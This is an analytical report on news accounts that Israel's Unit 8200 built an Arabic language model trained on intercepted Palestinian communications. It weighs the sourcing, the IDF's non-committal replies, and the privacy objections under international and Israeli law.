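# The Israeli military's response to reports of a Unit 8200 language model trained on Palestinian intercepts

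## What was reported about the model, and on what evidence

Unit 8200 is the signals intelligence unit of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). It intercepts and analyses communications, and is part of the Military Intelligence Directorate. Grey Dynamics' *Unit 8200* compares it to the US National Security Agency and traces its origins to the 1930s, under the British Mandate, when its first task was to eavesdrop on phone calls in neighbouring regions.

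On 6 March 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian online magazine +972 and +972's Hebrew sister site, Local Call, published a joint investigation into Unit 8200. The +972 article *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that the unit was building an Arabic language model and training it on intercepts, meaning phone calls and messages that Israeli surveillance had captured without the speakers' consent. Davies and Abraham (2025) described the same system (hereafter the 8200 model) in the Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. The IDF declined to answer the reporters' specific questions and gave a general assurance of professional care.

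A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. With enough text and computing power, it can also summarise, translate and answer questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. How well an LLM handles a given kind of language depends heavily on its training text, which explains much of the reported history of the 8200 model. An LLM trained mostly on newspapers and books will handle newspaper prose but make mistakes with a hurried phone call in dialect.

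### Who spoke to the reporters

Three anonymous Israeli security sources with knowledge of the model's development confirmed its existence to the reporters. The three outlets shared their reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation of the sources' account.

The three unnamed insiders may not all hold the same grievance. Yuval Abraham, who shared the Guardian byline, said in the Global Investigative Journalism Network article *+972 and Local Call* that some of his contacts in the security forces are whistleblowers who want other Israelis to know what is happening, while others talk openly because they consider everything Israel does in the war justified. He was describing his sources in general, and the motives of these three are unknown.

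The sources had good reason to stay anonymous. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered *NAZA*, a documentary about AI and killing in Gaza. Al-Monitor's *In their words* (2026) reports that 24 Israeli military and intelligence figures testify in the film with their identities protected. *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks* (Yehoshua, 2026) reported that within days the IDF was investigating the testimony from Unit 8200 and the possible use of classified material, and was seeking help from Shin Bet, the domestic security agency.

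Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff spoke under his own name in 2024, when he lectured at DefenseML, a conference in Tel Aviv, and presented himself as the project's lead. He said his team had set out to build the largest dataset it could, from "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic", and that the training material included "psychotic amounts" of intelligence information. This is probably the best single piece of evidence in the affair, because a named insider said it publicly to a professional audience. He may have exaggerated, though, since people who lecture on their own projects like them to sound big. His remark about all of Israel's Arabic data also describes what the team aimed to collect, not what it actually used.

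The outlets disagree about whether Sayedoff was still an intelligence officer at the time. +972 Magazine called him an intelligence officer, while The Jerusalem Post's report on the investigation called him a former intelligence officer who said he had taken part in the model's development. The difference matters a little because a serving officer describing a project at a conference comes close to an official acknowledgement, whereas a former officer speaks for himself. He may have been a reservist, which would make both descriptions defensible, but neither outlet says so.

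The other named witness is Ori Goshen, co-founder and co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that develops language models. He confirmed on the record that employees of his had worked on the project during their reserve duty. He was in a position to know this and had no obvious reason to invent it. His statement is evidence that the project existed and involved outside specialists, but not of what the training data contained.

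### From ChatGPT to a model of the unit's own

Sayedoff said that after ChatGPT's release, the IDF set up a dedicated intelligence team to find military uses for the technology. He recalled, with some irony, that the team imagined replacing intelligence officers with AI agents that would read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict the next terrorist.

A service such as ChatGPT runs on its owner's computers, so users' questions and attached documents leave their building. Goshen explained that an intelligence agency cannot work that way and has to run its AI on an internal system with no connection to other networks. Unit 8200 therefore asked OpenAI for direct access to its model, but OpenAI refused to let the unit integrate it into its offline system, +972 Magazine reported. The sourcing for this step is thinner than for most others, because the magazine places it amid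 Sayedoff's account without saying who supplied it, and OpenAI declined to comment. Despite the refusal, the IDF later bought access to OpenAI's products through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

The second obstacle was the language. Books, the press and formal correspondence across the region use a common standard Arabic, but people speak local dialects that differ from it in vocabulary and grammar. The models available at the time handled only the standard form. A source told the reporters that there are not enough transcripts of calls and WhatsApp chats online to train a model. The Military Intelligence Directorate concluded that it would need its own model, built on what Sayedoff called "the dialects that hate us".

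Some outside evidence supports the data shortage. In September 2023 the Israel Innovation Authority, the state agency for technology funding, announced about 30 million shekels for 17 projects to build and share Hebrew and Arabic language models and the data for them (*Next step in Artificial Intelligence applications in Hebrew and Arabic*, 2023). The funding suggests that these resources were scarce, but the programme was civilian and also covered Hebrew, so it is only weak evidence of the particular gap the unit faced.

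The turning point came in October 2023, when the mass call-up at the start of the Gaza war brought specialists from Google, Meta and Microsoft into Unit 8200 as reservists. One security source described their knowledge as "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide". Google told the reporters that it has employees who do reserve duty in various countries and that their work there is not connected to the company. Meta and Microsoft declined to comment. None of the three companies denied the reservists' role, and Goshen confirmed it for AI21 Labs, so it is among the better-supported claims in the story.

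The Jerusalem Post, summarizing the findings, wrote that the officers combined all the spoken Arabic the unit had ever obtained into a single collection. It covered Lebanese as well as Palestinian dialects, and the developers also trained the model on the military vocabulary of armed groups. Small talk was as useful as anything else. One security source gave the example of a caller who tells someone to come out because he is waiting outside the school. Such a call has no intelligence value, the source said, "but for a model like this, it's gold". The use of these ordinary calls is the basis for the objection that most of the speakers were under no suspicion.

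The collection's reported size, about 100 billion words, comes from one source. At 150 words a minute, that is about eleven million hours of speech. The unit reportedly used "millions" of conversations, but even ten million calls would have to last more than an hour each to produce that much text. Either there were hundreds of millions of conversations, or much of the text came from elsewhere. The second explanation is consistent with +972 Magazine's report that the unit obtained the words "in part" through surveillance. The figure is a plausible order of magnitude for a training set, but the reporting does not establish that all 100 billion words came from private Palestinian conversations.

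There is much less doubt that Israel holds raw material of this kind. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied the digital tools that the IDF uses in Gaza and found that they apparently rely on continuing surveillance of all Palestinian residents there, including data from before the war. Al-Monitor's report on *NAZA* also described Israel as monitoring Gaza's entire telecoms network, but that sentence introduces a film by one of the same journalists, so it is less independent evidence. Neither source discusses training an LLM. The evidence for that comes from Sayedoff's lecture, which establishes that intelligence material went into the model, and from the anonymous sources. Only the anonymous sources specify that this material was intercepted Palestinian conversations.

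### What the model was for, and what the unit already had

The sources said the model's main benefit would be to process large quantities of surveillance material quickly and "answer questions" about specific individuals. Goshen said an intelligence agency could ask such a system, for example, whether two people had ever met or whether someone had ever committed a particular act. Officers would no longer have to run keyword searches through separate databases and assemble the results themselves. Goshen was describing the technology in general, so his examples are not evidence of what Unit 8200 had planned.

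A language model trained on intercepts learns how Palestinians talk, but it can't reliably recall who said what on a certain day. To answer questions about a named person, developers normally connect the model to a searchable store of records, and the program looks up the relevant items before it replies. If the 8200 model works this way, it uses intercepts both as training data and as searchable records on individuals. None of the published accounts describes the design in that much detail.

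An intelligence source who had followed the military's work on language models described the purpose more broadly, saying that AI "amplifies power" and allows operations that draw on the data of far more people. The source spoke of being able to track human rights activists and to monitor Palestinian construction in Area C, the part of the West Bank under full Israeli control. This was the source's view of what such tools made possible, and the investigation did not document anyone using the 8200 model for either purpose.

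The reporting did document, in some detail, smaller language models that Unit 8200 already had in service. These classify material, transcribe and translate conversations from spoken Arabic into Hebrew, and make keyword searches efficient. They mainly benefit the IDF's West Bank division, whose commanders can now read raw intelligence in Hebrew without knowing Arabic or waiting for Unit 8200's language centres. Two sources said that the smaller models help the military find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. One source described a model that picks out people whose words suggest "troublemaking", and said that the military had also used language models to predict who might throw stones during raids on West Bank towns and villages.

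Summaries of the story often confuse these smaller models with the 8200 model. The testimony that language models have increased arrests in the West Bank concerns the smaller models. There is no such testimony about the 8200 model, but +972 Magazine inferred from how the military uses its existing tools that the large model would probably extend the same practices. The magazine presented this as an inference, and it is a reasonable one. According to the sources, the unit trained only the large model on its store of millions of Palestinian conversations.

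### Whether the model was in use

The joint investigation could not establish whether the IDF had deployed the 8200 model. Its sources said that training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear exactly how the military would use the model.

Seven weeks later, a different pair of reporters, Frenkel and Odenheimer (2025), described a working system in the New York Times. Their article, *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns*, covered AI tools that Israel had developed during the war. They interviewed nine senior Israeli and American security officials, according to the summary in Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*. One of the tools was an Arabic LLM from "the Studio", a hub that Unit 8200 had set up to adapt AI quickly to military needs. The IDF built a chatbot on this model to analyse text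 messages, social media posts and other Arabic material. After Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, in September 2024, the chatbot analysed reactions in Arabic-speaking countries.

The two stories very likely concern the same system, though outsiders cannot be certain because neither newsroom named the model it described. Both stories describe an Arabic LLM from Unit 8200, report a shortage of dialect text, and trace the expertise to people from Google, Meta and Microsoft. It would be odd for one unit to run two such projects at once with the same scarce specialists.

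On that assumption the dates can be reconciled. Ynetnews places the work within the 18 months before April 2025, or from late October 2023. According to the joint investigation, the project started earlier, after ChatGPT's release, but made little progress until the reservists arrived that same October. September 2024 falls within the period when, according to the investigation's sources, training was still under way. Developers commonly use an early version while they train the next one, and a unit at war would have had good reason to do so. It is also possible that the March 2025 sources knew about the training but had not heard about the model's first uses.

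The New York Times account makes it probable that some version of the model was in use by the autumn of 2024, which the joint investigation could not establish. It also strengthens the case that the model exists, although the same officials may have talked to both newsrooms. It adds less about the origin of the training text. Ynetnews relays the complaint that the available Arabic was often too formal, but doesn't say where the developers found spoken Arabic. Measuring how the Arab public reacted to Nasrallah's death is also a different task from answering questions about a named resident of the West Bank, which no source has described the 8200 model doing.

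## What the IDF confirmed, declined to answer and left undenied

The IDF could settle whether the two newsrooms described the same model, what text it was trained on and whether officers were using it. Reporters asked the IDF about the model in March 2025, and the New York Times asked about Israel's wartime AI tools that April. The IDF replied to all of them but gave no information about the model.

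A general assurance is a promise of good conduct so broad that it would fit whether a claim was true or false. A reply made up only of general assurances and refusals to answer, with or without reasons, is a non-confirmation, because it neither confirms nor denies the specific claim. American lawyers call a deliberate non-confirmation a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA would not discuss in the 1970s.

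### The replies of March and April 2025

The IDF Spokesperson, the military's press office, declined to address specific questions from +972 Magazine and its partners, citing "the sensitive nature of the information". It added that any use of technological tools goes through a "rigorous process led by professionals" to ensure "maximum accuracy". This assurance applies to all the IDF's tools, so it does not confirm that Unit 8200 trained an LLM.

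An IDF spokesperson declined to answer the Guardian's questions about the LLM, and said only that the military uses "various intelligence methods to identify and thwart terrorist activity". The IDF also did not answer when the newspaper asked how Unit 8200 keeps its machine learning models from making inaccuracies and biases worse, or how the military protects Palestinians' privacy rights when it trains models on sensitive personal data.

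The IDF gave its broadest refusal to The Jerusalem Post, saying it could not give details on "specific means and methods, including the information processing processes". That covers both how the IDF collects intercepts and what it does with them afterwards. Most safeguards would apply after collection.

The Jerusalem Post also quoted the IDF describing a "meticulous process" with the "integral involvement of professional personnel", but did not make clear whom the IDF was addressing. The quote comes right after a sentence about the Guardian's unanswered question on errors and bias, and the Post attributes it only to "they". The IDF may have given this general assurance to the Guardian as its answer on errors, or it may have been speaking to the Post, in which case the Guardian may have received no answer on errors at all.

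The IDF most likely sent all the outlets much the same prepared text in Hebrew. The "meticulous process" line closely matches the one in +972 Magazine, and the line about thwarting terrorism appears in both the Guardian and The Jerusalem Post with small differences in translation. If so, the three sets of quotations are one reply and don't independently confirm each other.

In April 2025 the IDF gave the New York Times a similar answer. It cited the "confidential nature" of its technologies and said it was committed to using such tools lawfully and responsibly. The assurances that the three outlets quoted in March had covered accuracy and professional care, but not legality or privacy.

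The table sorts these replies by question.

| Question | What the IDF answered | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model exist? | It declined questions about the model. | Refusal |
| Did the training text come from intercepts? | It declined, and told The Jerusalem Post that it could not discuss how it processes information. | Refusal |
| Is the model in use? | It declined, and in April cited the "confidential nature" of its technologies. | Refusal |
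| How does Unit 8200 control errors and bias? | It gave no answer about the model, only a line about a rigorous process for all tools. | General assurance |
| How does the IDF protect Palestinians' privacy? | It would not say. | Refusal |

The IDF neither confirmed nor denied anything about the model, including its existence, the use of intercepts, the figure of 100 billion words and the reservists' part in the work. In the replies that the outlets quoted, it also did not challenge the three anonymous sources or distance itself from Sayedoff, who had lectured publicly on the project.

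### Tools that the IDF has discussed

The IDF is much more forthcoming about some of its other tools. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a web page the IDF published on 18 June 2024, names and describes two of them. Habsora ("the Gospel") combines separate datasets and suggests buildings and other physical objects that an analyst might examine for links to an armed group. Lavender is a database that organises and cross-references intelligence about members of armed groups in Gaza. Press reports had claimed that the two systems selected targets autonomously and that the IDF's use of them broke international law. The IDF called both claims "completely false".

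The IDF also said its rules require a trained analyst to examine the basis for any suggestion independently, and forbid identifying a target from the tool's output alone. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. This is the most detailed public account of the analyst review that the IDF says accompanies its use of data tools.

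The IDF updated the page on 19 October 2026, more than nineteen months after the joint investigation. The updated version still does not mention a language model, training data or arrests. It lists "communications interceptions" among the sources that analysts may use to identify military targets. This confirms that intercepts are used in targeting, but not that anyone trained a model on them. The rules on the page apply only to strikes. The main fear about the 8200 model is that it will lead to more arrests in the West Bank, and the page contains no safeguards for those.

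In a 2024 reply to the Guardian, which it published on its own website, the IDF denied using AI to pick out members of armed groups or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". Sayedoff recalled his team joking about that kind of prediction, but the IDF was describing how it identified military targets at the time. The statement would not cover a model still in training, or one that answers questions about what people have said, so it is not a denial of the 8200 model. According to the Jerusalem Post, the IDF also told the Washington Post that claims its use of AI endangers lives were "off the mark".

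The IDF's most combative reply was to the documentary *NAZA*. On 11 September 2026 it "categorically" rejected the film's allegations and objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reproduced the seven-point rebuttal that followed on 1 October. In the rebuttal, the IDF said that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike" and that Lavender is not a list of approved targets. None of the seven points concerns the 8200 model.

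Genie is a closer comparison, because it is a chatbot. In April 2025, about a month after the joint investigation, the IDF showed it to the Israeli news site Ynet. Wullman's *Like ChatGPT, only secret* describes a web page on the military's closed network where commanders type questions in ordinary language, such as which unit first raided Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and get answers drawn from operational records. Genie had launched a month earlier and was already running in all the military's command centres, although its developers called it a trial version that they did not yet fully trust for decisions.

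The head of the development team, identified as Captain D., volunteered that "the biggest AI challenge is accuracy" and explained how his team dealt with it. Genie uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from a searchable store of records. The team limits it to approved sources, and each answer comes with references that a commander can check. The Guardian asked for this kind of information about Unit 8200's models and did not get it.

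Two differences between the projects may explain some of the contrast. Genie belongs to the directorate that runs the IDF's computers and communications, while Unit 8200 is part of Military Intelligence. Genie also uses the army's own operational data. Wullman writes that the IDF is adapting open-source models instead of building one from scratch. In context, this describes how Genie works and does not contradict the March reports about what Unit 8200 built.

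### No later statement on the model

The IDF has since reorganised its AI work, which gave it several occasions to mention the 8200 model. The process began before the joint investigation, when the defence ministry created a hub for military AI and autonomy. Greenberg (2025) reported the hub's creation that January in *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research*. In December 2025 the IDF closed Lotem, the technology unit behind Genie, and replaced it with an AI Division and a Spectrum Division, which handles communications and electronic warfare.

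*IDF restructures tech divisions*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, contains more about language models than any other report on the reorganisation. It reports that the new AI Division brings together units that already train such models on data from combat, logistics and manpower. The army wanted to train models in one place, partly for data security and partly because of the cost, and had tripled its stock of graphics processors since the eve of the war. It is therefore publicly known that the IDF trains language models and what sort of data some of them use, but Globes does not list intercepts among that data.

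In September 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, announced a branch for unmanned systems and AI. *Robotics wars* (Swan, 2026) reported that the branch would oversee robotic systems on land, at sea and in the air, and that Zamir expected it to be running by early December. The IDF had set it up by 2 November, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION*, which covers Zamir's speech that day to a military forum on adopting AI. Zamir spoke of AI improving intelligence and decision-making, but neither account mentions an Arabic model or Unit 8200.

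As of early December 2026, the IDF appears to have made no public statement about the 8200 model since its replies of March and April 2025. Outsiders can infer little from the reorganisation about what happened to the model. The new branch deals mainly with robotic systems, and the AI Division belongs to the communications and cyber defence directorate, so neither would be the natural place to announce an intelligence tool.

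### How far the case for secrecy reaches

The IDF told reporters that the information was sensitive without explaining why, but its reasons are easy to infer. Members of an armed group who learn that Unit 8200 can process a particular dialect or messaging app in bulk may switch to couriers or code words, or stage false conversations to mislead it. Details of the training data would also reveal whose networks the unit has entered. If the IDF confirmed that the data includes Lebanese dialects, for instance, Hezbollah would learn something about the security of its own phones. Israel was at war when the reporters asked, and disclosing such details could have led to deaths.

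This is a good argument for not describing the training data. It is nearly as good for not saying whether the model is in use, since an adversary could use that information to work out when to change its habits. It is weaker for not confirming that the model exists, because Sayedoff had already described the project in a conference lecture, from which any competent adversary could have learned of it. Official confirmation would still have given foreign governments and courts an admission, which they can act on more easily than a press report.

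The argument for secrecy mostly fails for safeguards. If the IDF had said that an analyst must listen to the original recording before acting on the model's answer, or that someone outside the development team tests the model for errors, this would not have helped anyone avoid interception. The IDF's conduct supports this point, since it published its approval rules for strikes during the war and let the Genie team explain its error controls to a newspaper.

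Some disclosures would help an adversary. Error rates for each dialect would show where the model is weakest, and if the IDF announced that it excludes calls to doctors from the training data, a militant might pose as a patient. The IDF could withhold such details and still say whether it measures errors and whether any rule limits what it may do with the conversations of people who are not under suspicion.

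A better defence of the silence is that the Guardian assumed the disputed claim in its privacy question. By explaining how it protects Palestinians when it trains models on their personal data, the IDF would have admitted that it trains such models. But it could have stated the rules that would apply to any model trained on intercepts without saying whether one existed. Its standing procedure for strikes is already that general, covering all tools, named and unnamed.

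The IDF's refusal to discuss safeguards also makes the model harder for outsiders to assess. Human Rights Watch found in 2024 that it was not possible to document when and where the IDF was using its digital tools in Gaza. When outsiders cannot observe a tool in use, published rules are one of the few things they can examine, and the IDF has not published any for the 8200 model.

### Why a missing denial is not a confirmation

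The IDF's refusal to answer is evidence that the story is true only to the extent that the IDF would refuse more often when a report is true than when it is false. Intelligence agencies try to keep that difference small, because if they denied every false report and stayed silent about the true ones, people could tell which reports were true.

Suppose, for illustration, that the IDF would decline to comment on 95 of every 100 true reports of this kind and 80 of every 100 false ones. A reader who first gave the report a 50 per cent chance of being true would raise that only to about 54 per cent after the IDF declined to comment. But the IDF does deny some stories, as it did with Lavender and *NAZA*. If it would let only 50 of every 100 false reports pass without a denial, the same reader would arrive at about 66 per cent.

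The true figure is probably nearer the lower one. The IDF's denials mostly answered accusations of unlawful or careless killing, which carry legal consequences and which it has strong reasons to contest. A report that a signals intelligence unit is building a tool to analyse signals is much less damaging, and many Israelis would think it reflects well on the unit. The IDF's silence is therefore only weak evidence that the model exists, and there is already stronger evidence from Sayedoff and from Goshen of AI21 Labs.

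The IDF's reply is even weaker evidence for the reported details, because it would have been the same whether the reporters had got all of them right or several wrong. If the unit had used 20 billion words rather than the reported 100 billion, for example, a spokesperson could not have corrected the figure without confirming that the model existed. The same applies to the share of the text that came from intercepts and the date when training began.

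## Privacy: training on the conversations of people not under suspicion

The IDF would not say how it protects the privacy of the Palestinians whose calls it intercepts, so critics have had to rely on what the sources described. Their criticism often does not distinguish between intercepting a conversation, storing it, training a model on it and querying the model about a person.

Interception takes away the speakers' control over who hears them, even if no officer ever listens. People who know about it may also stop speaking freely. *Who Will Watch the Watchmen?* (Cahane, 2020) lists this chilling effect among the harms of mass surveillance.

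Storing calls lets officers listen later to people who did not interest them when the calls were made. According to August 2025 reporting excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, Israel had long intercepted phone calls in the occupied territories, but a newer archive on Microsoft's cloud let officers play back the calls of far more people.

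In training, a program processes the text of a conversation and slightly adjusts the model's numerical settings so that the model predicts such text better. No officer has to hear the call. If the unit later deletes the recording, it would usually have to retrain the finished model to remove the conversation's influence.

An officer's query to the model can lead to one named person being questioned or arrested, even if that person's calls were not in the training data.

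### The call outside the school

One security source described a call from someone waiting outside a school. An analyst looking for planned attacks would discard it, but it can help train a language model because it contains features of speech that newspapers lack, such as clipped phrases and local vocabulary. The caller's identity and reason for being at the school do not matter for this purpose.

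Surveillance normally depends on suspicion, however weak. An agency listens to someone because he may know or do something that matters, and it has a reason to stop when the suspicion comes to nothing. Bulk interception already weakens the link to suspicion, since the agency captures everybody's calls, but it does so to find the few that are important. Training a model makes the other calls valuable too. An innocent call is as useful as a suspicious one for teaching the model Arabic, and there are far more innocent calls. The unit then has a reason to keep them all, even if it knows that every speaker is harmless.

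Cahane calls it "purpose creep" when data is used for a purpose other than the one for which an agency acquired it. The term seems to fit here, although a defender of the unit could reply that the purpose has not changed, because the model is also meant to prevent attacks. That reply holds only if the model has no other use. The intelligence source who spoke of tracking human rights activists and Palestinian construction thought such tools could do much more than prevent attacks.

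A better defence compares the model to a human linguist. An officer who monitors calls for years becomes fluent in the dialect, partly by hearing thousands of innocent conversations, and few people would call this a further violation of anyone's privacy. On this view, any wrong lies in the interception, and training adds nothing to it. But building a training set requires keeping millions of calls, which training an officer does not. A model can also retain far more of the exact wording than a person can.

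If a passage recurs often enough in the training text, the model may in effect store it, which engineers call memorisation. A user who types the opening words can then get the rest back verbatim, sometimes including names or phone numbers. Larger models tend to memorise more, and developers can reduce the problem by removing duplicates and personal details before training. The school call, if it occurred once among millions, would probably not be recoverable, but an address that a family repeated in hundreds of calls might be.

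Nothing is publicly known about whether the 8200 model reproduces its training text, or whether its developers checked. If the model does reproduce it, an officer could come across private words without opening the archive of recordings, and rules that restrict access to the archive would not prevent this.

### Three objections

Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, objected to training the model on the conversations of people whom nobody suspected of a crime. He told +972 Magazine and its partners that the unit had taken "highly personal information" from them to build a tool that officers might later use to decide whom to suspect.

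The information is clearly personal. One call about a lift home reveals little, but several years of someone's calls will include illnesses, debts and family quarrels. Most of the speakers were very likely not suspects, given the reported scale of the collection. The claim that the unit trained the model on Palestinian conversations depends mainly on the anonymous sources.

Campbell's point about suspicion is a prediction that the model would be used to incriminate people like those whose calls it was trained on. The sources expected the model to answer questions about individuals, and Goshen of AI21 Labs said that LLMs could help intelligence agencies generate lists of "suspects" for arrest, though he was speaking about the technology in general. If the unit used the model only to translate recordings it already had grounds to examine, the prediction would be wrong. Campbell could then still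 object that the speakers never agreed to the use of their calls, but not that they were helping to build a tool for incriminating others like them.

The Jerusalem Post quoted Campbell as concluding that the model was "invasive and incompatible with human rights". This conclusion also requires the unstated premise that an agency may not use innocent people's private conversations in this way without their consent or a very strong need. Most people would probably accept that rule for their own calls. But the rule allows an exception for need, so even with it, Campbell's four premises do not establish his conclusion.

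Nadim Nashif, the director of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, objected more broadly, telling the reporters that Palestinians had become "subjects in Israel's laboratory", where it develops techniques for maintaining an apartheid and occupation regime. Unlike participants in ordinary research, West Bank Palestinians cannot consent or withdraw, and they have no vote for the government that rules them through its military. Removing names from the training data would meet part of Campbell's objection but none of Nashif's, because he objects to the purpose of the work and to who controls it. His argument will persuade few people who do not already share his view of the occupation. The word "laboratory" may suggest that Israel tests techniques on Palestinians before using them elsewhere, but the joint investigation contains no evidence that anyone outside Israel has received the 8200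 model.

The third critic, a former Western spy chief, said that Israel's use of Palestinian communications let it apply AI in ways "that would not be acceptable" among other spy agencies. The Jerusalem Post relayed the remark without naming the speaker. The opinion is informed but hard to check. American and British agencies have also collected ordinary people's communications in bulk, as Edward Snowden's leaks showed in 2013, and outsiders do not know what those agencies now train on. +972 Magazine reported that the CIA has a ChatGPT-like tool for analysing open-source information, which is much less sensitive.

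Some countries have laws that would make such a project difficult. *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem* (Cahane, 2021) cites a ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners even when it conducts mass surveillance abroad. But it also notes that surveillance laws around the world tend to be looser for national security than for policing. The spy chief may therefore have been describing the habits of a few agencies rather than a general standard.

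### Article 17 and the occupied territories

Israel ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1991. Article 17 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy or correspondence. In *An International Right to Privacy*, Waters (2019) applied the article to Unit 8200's reported surveillance of uninvolved Palestinians and concluded that the surveillance was both arbitrary and unlawful. Waters, a former IDF captain, was then a law student at Georgetown University.

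Israel holds that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not apply in the occupied territories. Under Article 2(1), a state must respect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". In reports to the UN Human Rights Committee in 2001 and 2013, Israel argued that the Covenant protects only people who meet both conditions, and that the laws of war apply in the territories instead of human rights law.

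Waters accepts that people ordinarily read the word "and" this way, but argues that this reading would make other parts of the treaty absurd. A citizen's right to return home, for example, would protect only citizens who were already there. The drafting history also counts against Israel. The United States wanted the reference to territory to avoid a duty to secure everyone's rights in occupied Germany, Austria and Japan. But Eleanor Roosevelt, its chief delegate, recognised that the Covenant would apply to American troops abroad.

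The Human Rights Committee has rejected Israel's reading of the Covenant, as did the International Court of Justice in its 2004 opinion on the separation barrier. Israel's own Supreme Court has repeatedly assumed that the Covenant applies in the territories, without ruling that it does. Israel's argument is therefore weak, at least for the West Bank. It is stronger for Lebanon, whose population Israel does not govern. The training data reportedly included Lebanese dialects. The International Court of Justice held that the Covenant covers what a state does abroad "in the exercise of its jurisdiction", and intercepting a call in Beirut may not qualify. Human Rights Watch takes the wider view that governments must respect people's privacy wherever they live, because digital surveillance now reaches across borders.

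If the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applies, an interference with privacy is unlawful unless legislation provides for it precisely enough that people can foresee it. The Human Rights Committee considers even a lawful interference arbitrary unless it is necessary in the circumstances and proportional to its aim.

These tests do not rule out all mass surveillance. Cahane notes that international standards do not ban it absolutely, and the European Court of Human Rights has accepted it where legislation provides adequate safeguards. The court's rulings do not bind Israel, but Waters uses them as a guide to Article 17. In 2021 the court's Grand Chamber described bulk interception as a process that becomes more intrusive as it moves from capturing data to having an analyst examine it. Training a model is hard to place on that scale because it uses the full content of the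 calls without anyone having to examine it.

The IDF has a reasonable case that using the intercepts was necessary. Preventing attacks is a legitimate aim, and the unit had a shortage of spoken Arabic. It could instead have used public social media posts, which contain plenty of written dialect, or paid volunteers to record phone conversations, as speech researchers do. Such recordings usually amount to hundreds or thousands of hours, however, while the reported dataset would be equivalent to millions. A model trained on these alternatives would probably have been worse, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

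Proportionality is harder to assess because it depends on undisclosed facts, such as whether the developers removed names before training and whether the unit limits the questions officers may ask. It also depends on the aim, since preventing a shooting could justify far more intrusion than monitoring unauthorised building. A critic may therefore find it easier to argue that the training was unlawful, which depends on whether Israel has published a law that provides for it.

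Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the laws of war take precedence during armed conflict, so an interference with privacy that would be arbitrary in peacetime may not be arbitrary then. This helps the IDF most with calls that the unit intercepted in Gaza after 7 October 2023, and less with older recordings, of which there must be many if the team came anywhere near its aim of collecting everything. Human Rights Watch considers that Israel gathered its pre-war data on Gaza in a way incompatible with human rights law. In its press release *Gaza* (2024), the organisation added that Israel, as an occupying power, should ensure that its digital tools do not violate Palestinians' privacy. It had sent the military detailed questions that May and had received no answer by September.

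Article 4 of the Covenant also lets a state suspend some obligations during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Waters found that Article 4 did not excuse surveillance of civilians with no link to violence, but he was writing four years before the October 2023 attack, which made any claim of emergency much stronger.

### What Israeli law allows

Israel's Basic Law: Human Dignity and Liberty, which has constitutional status, gives "every person" a right to privacy and protects the confidentiality of conversations. The state may limit this right by a law that serves a proper purpose and goes no further than necessary. Waters writes in a footnote, without arguing the point in detail, that neither this law nor Israel's privacy and wiretapping statutes cover Palestinian residents of the occupied territories.

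Under the Wiretap Law of 1979, the police need a warrant from a senior district judge, while Shin Bet needs only a minister's approval. According to the State of Israel's *Report on Developments in the Privacy and Personal Data Protection Regime* (2017), prepared for the European Union, either the prime minister or the defence minister can give it. The approval must identify the person or the line if these are known in advance, and it lasts at most three months. Even this looser procedure is meant for listening to particular people, so it is poorly suited to building a dataset that improves with every additional speaker.

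It is less clear which rules apply to Unit 8200. Cahane wrote in 2021 that no specific law directly regulated the unit's signals intelligence. The government stated in its 2017 report that the IDF's intelligence gathering complied with Israeli and international law, but said it "cannot elaborate" on the methods. Reporters got much the same answer in 2025. According to slides from a Hebrew University conference, the legal basis for Israel's online surveillance is deficient, partly because it relies on secret rules.

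The Privacy Protection Law of 1981 mentions military intelligence mainly to exempt it. Under section 19(b), security agencies and their employees bear no responsibility for infringements "reasonably committed within the scope of their functions". The law defines security agencies to include the IDF's intelligence division. The government's report presents section 19(b) as protection for individual employees, but the section's wording also covers the agencies.

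A claimant could argue that training a model on the calls of uninvolved people was not reasonable. But he would first have to show that the unit had used his calls, and the same law excludes security agencies' databases from the general right to see one's own data.

Amendment 13 to this law, which took effect in 2025, strengthened privacy enforcement in general but reduced outside supervision of the security agencies. In 2017 the government had listed the database registrar, a privacy regulator, among the bodies that supervised them. *The Knesset Enacted a Key Amendment to the Israeli Protection of Privacy*, a summary by the law firm Pearl Cohen, reports that the amendment exempts security and defence agencies from the Privacy Protection Authority's oversight and gives them internal privacy inspectors instead. The authority will guide those inspectors, according to DataGuidance. The authority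 described the amendment as enhancing the privacy of "Israeli residents" in a statement reproduced by the Library of Congress (2025). This wording suggests whom the regulator had in mind, though it is not a legal definition of whom the law protects.

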